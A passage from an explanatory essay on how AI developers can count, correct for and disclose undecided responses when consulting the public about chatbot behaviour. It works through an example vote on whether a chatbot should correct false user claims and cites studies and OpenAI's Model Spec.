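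A developer can find out what people want by asking a follow-up question: "People disagree about whether a chatbot should correct users who say something false, and many are unsure. For now, which of these would you accept?" The options could be:

- It corrects users unless they ask it not to.
- It corrects users only if they ask it to.
- Each user chooses a setting before starting.
- It explains why others dispute the claim and lets the user judge.
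- The company sets no rule.
- The company keeps the current behaviour while it asks more people.
- I have no opinion.

Everyone should get this question, since people with firm views also have to live with the result. Respondents should be able to tick several options, because similar options can split the vote. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group where 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Similarly, people who want users to be in control could divide their votes among the first three options above.

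#### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have asked this question of people who had declined to answer. The closest large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on political issues and, separately, how much they approved of AI responses about those issues. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for responses with a short paragraph for each side than for responses that took the participant's own side. The two sides' approval of these balanced responses differed by less than 5% on average.

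People with firm opinions can therefore be happy with an AI that doesn't take a side. The study compared people for and against each policy, so it doesn't show whether undecided people would be happy with an AI that does take a side. Stray and colleagues note that their method works with more than two groups, so a developer could add undecided people as a third. The scoring would need care, because it converts ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts a neutral rating as 0.5. If half of a group strongly approves and half is neutral, the score is 0.75, the same as if everyone mildly approved.

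Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a language-model chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when replying to three divisive prompts, one of which asked for advice about abortion. One participant said the AI should encourage the person to make their own choice, and another said it should help them find people with more life experience. Neither answer requires a settled view on abortion, so an undecided person could give one. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if others had not voted their value the wisest. However, the chatbot may have influenced what people said they valued.

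For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 people, asking each to choose between kidney patients and to say what they thought of using AI for such decisions. Some were unsure about their own choices, while most were cautiously optimistic about AI. A few wanted contested facts about a patient, such as the number of dependents, to count only a little or only to break ties. People who hesitate over a question may therefore still have specific ideas about the rule for deciding it.

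### The argument over correcting for indecision

A developer who doesn't ask a follow-up question can instead estimate what undecided people would have said. Conitzer, who also worked on the kidney experiments, and colleagues ask whether this is legitimate. Correcting answers this way seems to assume that indecision hides a person's "true" values, and they question whether such values exist. They also ask whether it could remove valuable information or give developers a way to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open.

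One argument for correcting is that every way of handling the 40 passes involves an assumption, including dropping them and reporting 58%. Some people who decline do have a view, and ignoring it can make the result misleading. In the New York election described earlier, correcting for this brought Berinsky's estimate close to the actual result. If a group declines more often because the questions are hard to follow, not correcting leaves that group with less influence.

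One argument against treating forced choices as people's true values is that, unlike an election result, those values may not exist in any form that a model could recover. A developer who treats the forced choices in the kidney experiment this way counts requests for a coin flip as votes, many of them for a rule that those people had declined to apply.

Developers could also easily abuse assumptions about the people who passed. In the chatbot vote, a developer who likes the rule could assume that 70% of them lean towards it and report 63% support. One who dislikes it could assume 30% and report 47%. Either could find a plausible model to justify the assumption.

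Much of this disagreement goes away if the developer says what the correction is meant to predict. The developer can go back to some of the people who passed and check a prediction of how they would vote if they had to, or after reading an explanation. A correction meant to recover true values can't be tested this way, so nobody should rely on it. Choosing the method before seeing the votes makes abuse harder. Neither precaution records that 40 people declined, so the developer still has to publish that number alongside any corrected figure.

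### What a specification can ask for

If many people are still undecided after all this, the developer can deal with that in its model specification in at least six ways.

| Behaviour | Reason for declining that it suits | What happens when a user says something false |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt no rule | Objection to the company setting one | The chatbot does whatever its training has led to |
| Set a reversible default | No opinion, or indifference | It corrects the error until the user asks it to stop |
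| Present the considerations | Conflict between values, or options that are hard to compare | It explains the evidence and any real disagreement |
| Ask the user | A belief that the answer depends on the person | It follows a setting that the user chose earlier |
| Randomise | Indifference, or unwillingness to be responsible | It corrects half of users, chosen by chance |
| Gather more input | Missing information, or an unknown reason | It keeps its current behaviour while the company asks again |

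OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes versions of most of these. Quotations are from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates, including one in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

#### No rule or a default

Without a rule, the model makes the decision itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this argument against replacing detailed guidance with a general instruction to be helpful and safe. People who object to a company's rules may like leaving the decision to the model even less. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found an average preference for AI of 46.9 when it applied moral rules and 34.5 when it had to make the moral decision itself.

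Doing nothing is sometimes the safer choice. OpenAI tells its models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict. That works well for an AI agent about to delete files. In a conversation, though, staying silent about a false claim isn't neutral, because it is what the 25 people who voted against correction wanted.

When people have no opinion, a default is often better than a hard rule. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which it describes as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults change only if the user explicitly asks, while others can also change with the context.

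The difference matters for the chatbot rule because, if context is enough, the chatbot can leave a deliberate falsehood in a joke alone without being told to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and OpenAI recommends replying that some people believe in it and some don't. It marks a flat "no" as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. Some of the 40 people who passed may have had exceptions like this in mind.

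A vote of 35 to 25 with 40 passes is a weak basis for a hard rule, although a developer may have safety reasons for one whatever the public thinks. It is also a weak basis for a default that could cause irreversible harm. Users can switch corrections back on at any time, but that won't help someone who has already taken the wrong dose of a medicine. The developer could therefore have the chatbot always correct dangerous errors and let users switch off other corrections.

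#### Considerations, questions and coin flips

When respondents are torn, it makes sense for an AI to present the considerations. OpenAI tells its models to give relevant context on most moral questions "without taking a stance", but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda" rather than a neutral alternative.

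OpenAI instructs its models to follow the evidence on factual questions. If 40% of people said they didn't know whether the Earth is flat, a chatbot still shouldn't present the two sides as equal. Public indecision is a reason for balance only on questions of values. In the chatbot vote, people are undecided about whether to correct a false claim, not about whether the claim is false.

If respondents believe the answer depends on the person, it makes sense for the AI to ask the user. OpenAI recommends clarifying questions when a user's intent is unclear, but also tells models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial" ones. Asking before each correction would defeat the purpose, because "Would you like to know whether that's true?" already suggests that it isn't. Asking once at the start would be enough.

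Randomising is easiest to defend when something can't be shared, such as a kidney. According to McElfresh and colleagues, many philosophers accept a coin flip between options that are equal in value. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying a chatbot's answers could also be fair on controversial questions, because any single answer leaves something out. But each user normally sees only one answer, and a chatbot can include several views in it. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest using voting rules to select a few representative answers for the chatbot to list together.

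In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. OpenAI recommends that the model say it is "flipping an imaginary coin" and has landed on yes, which lets the user see that the answer is arbitrary. Users could not see that a chatbot's choice was arbitrary if it secretly corrected half of them.

#### Asking again

Gathering more input is the right choice when people lacked information or the developer doesn't know why they declined to answer. The developer needs to set a deadline and a temporary rule to use until then, because otherwise the AI's current behaviour could continue indefinitely without anyone having chosen it.

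The second round should test the proposed rule itself. OpenAI's collective alignment study found that participants agreed with its existing specification about 80% of the time. The areas of disagreement included criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which is close to the question of correcting false claims. OpenAI acknowledged that it would need to ask participants directly about each proposed change and its effects to learn what they thought of its proposals.

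In the chatbot example, the developer might propose this rule: "Correct errors that could cause harm, and otherwise follow the user's setting." The rule could win over many of the people who passed but lose some of the 35 who wanted every error corrected. The developer can't tell from the original votes which effect would be larger.

### What to disclose

A report on what people want from AI should give readers enough information to recount the votes themselves. For the chatbot vote, with the age groups from the earlier example, the essential entries would look like this:

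| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and options | "An AI chatbot should correct users who say something false." Agree, disagree or pass. The form did not ask for reasons. |
| Votes | 35 agree, 25 disagree, 40 pass |
| Non-answers by group | 35 of 55 people over 50 passed (64%), as did 5 of 45 younger people (11%) |
| Counting rule | The developer left passes out. It chose this rule before the vote but did not tell participants. |
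| Result under that rule | 58% |
| Results under other rules | 55% with half votes, 49% if people who passed match voters of their own age, 35% if passes count against |
| Bounds | 35% to 75% |

The entry on options should include the exact button labels in every language. If people could decline in several ways, the report should count each separately. It should also give the number of people who never saw the question or left before reaching it, since they are not among the 40.

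If a consultation has hundreds of statements, the developer can put the full table in a data file and report how many statements would cross the threshold under one counting rule but not another. Readers also need to know which statements these are, because the developer's choice of rule decided their outcome.

The specification should then mark which rules have majority support under every reasonable way of counting non-answers, and which are the developer's own judgment on questions where the public was undecided. In this example, a rule that chatbots should correct users belongs in the second category, even though a headline reporting 58% support would be accurate.
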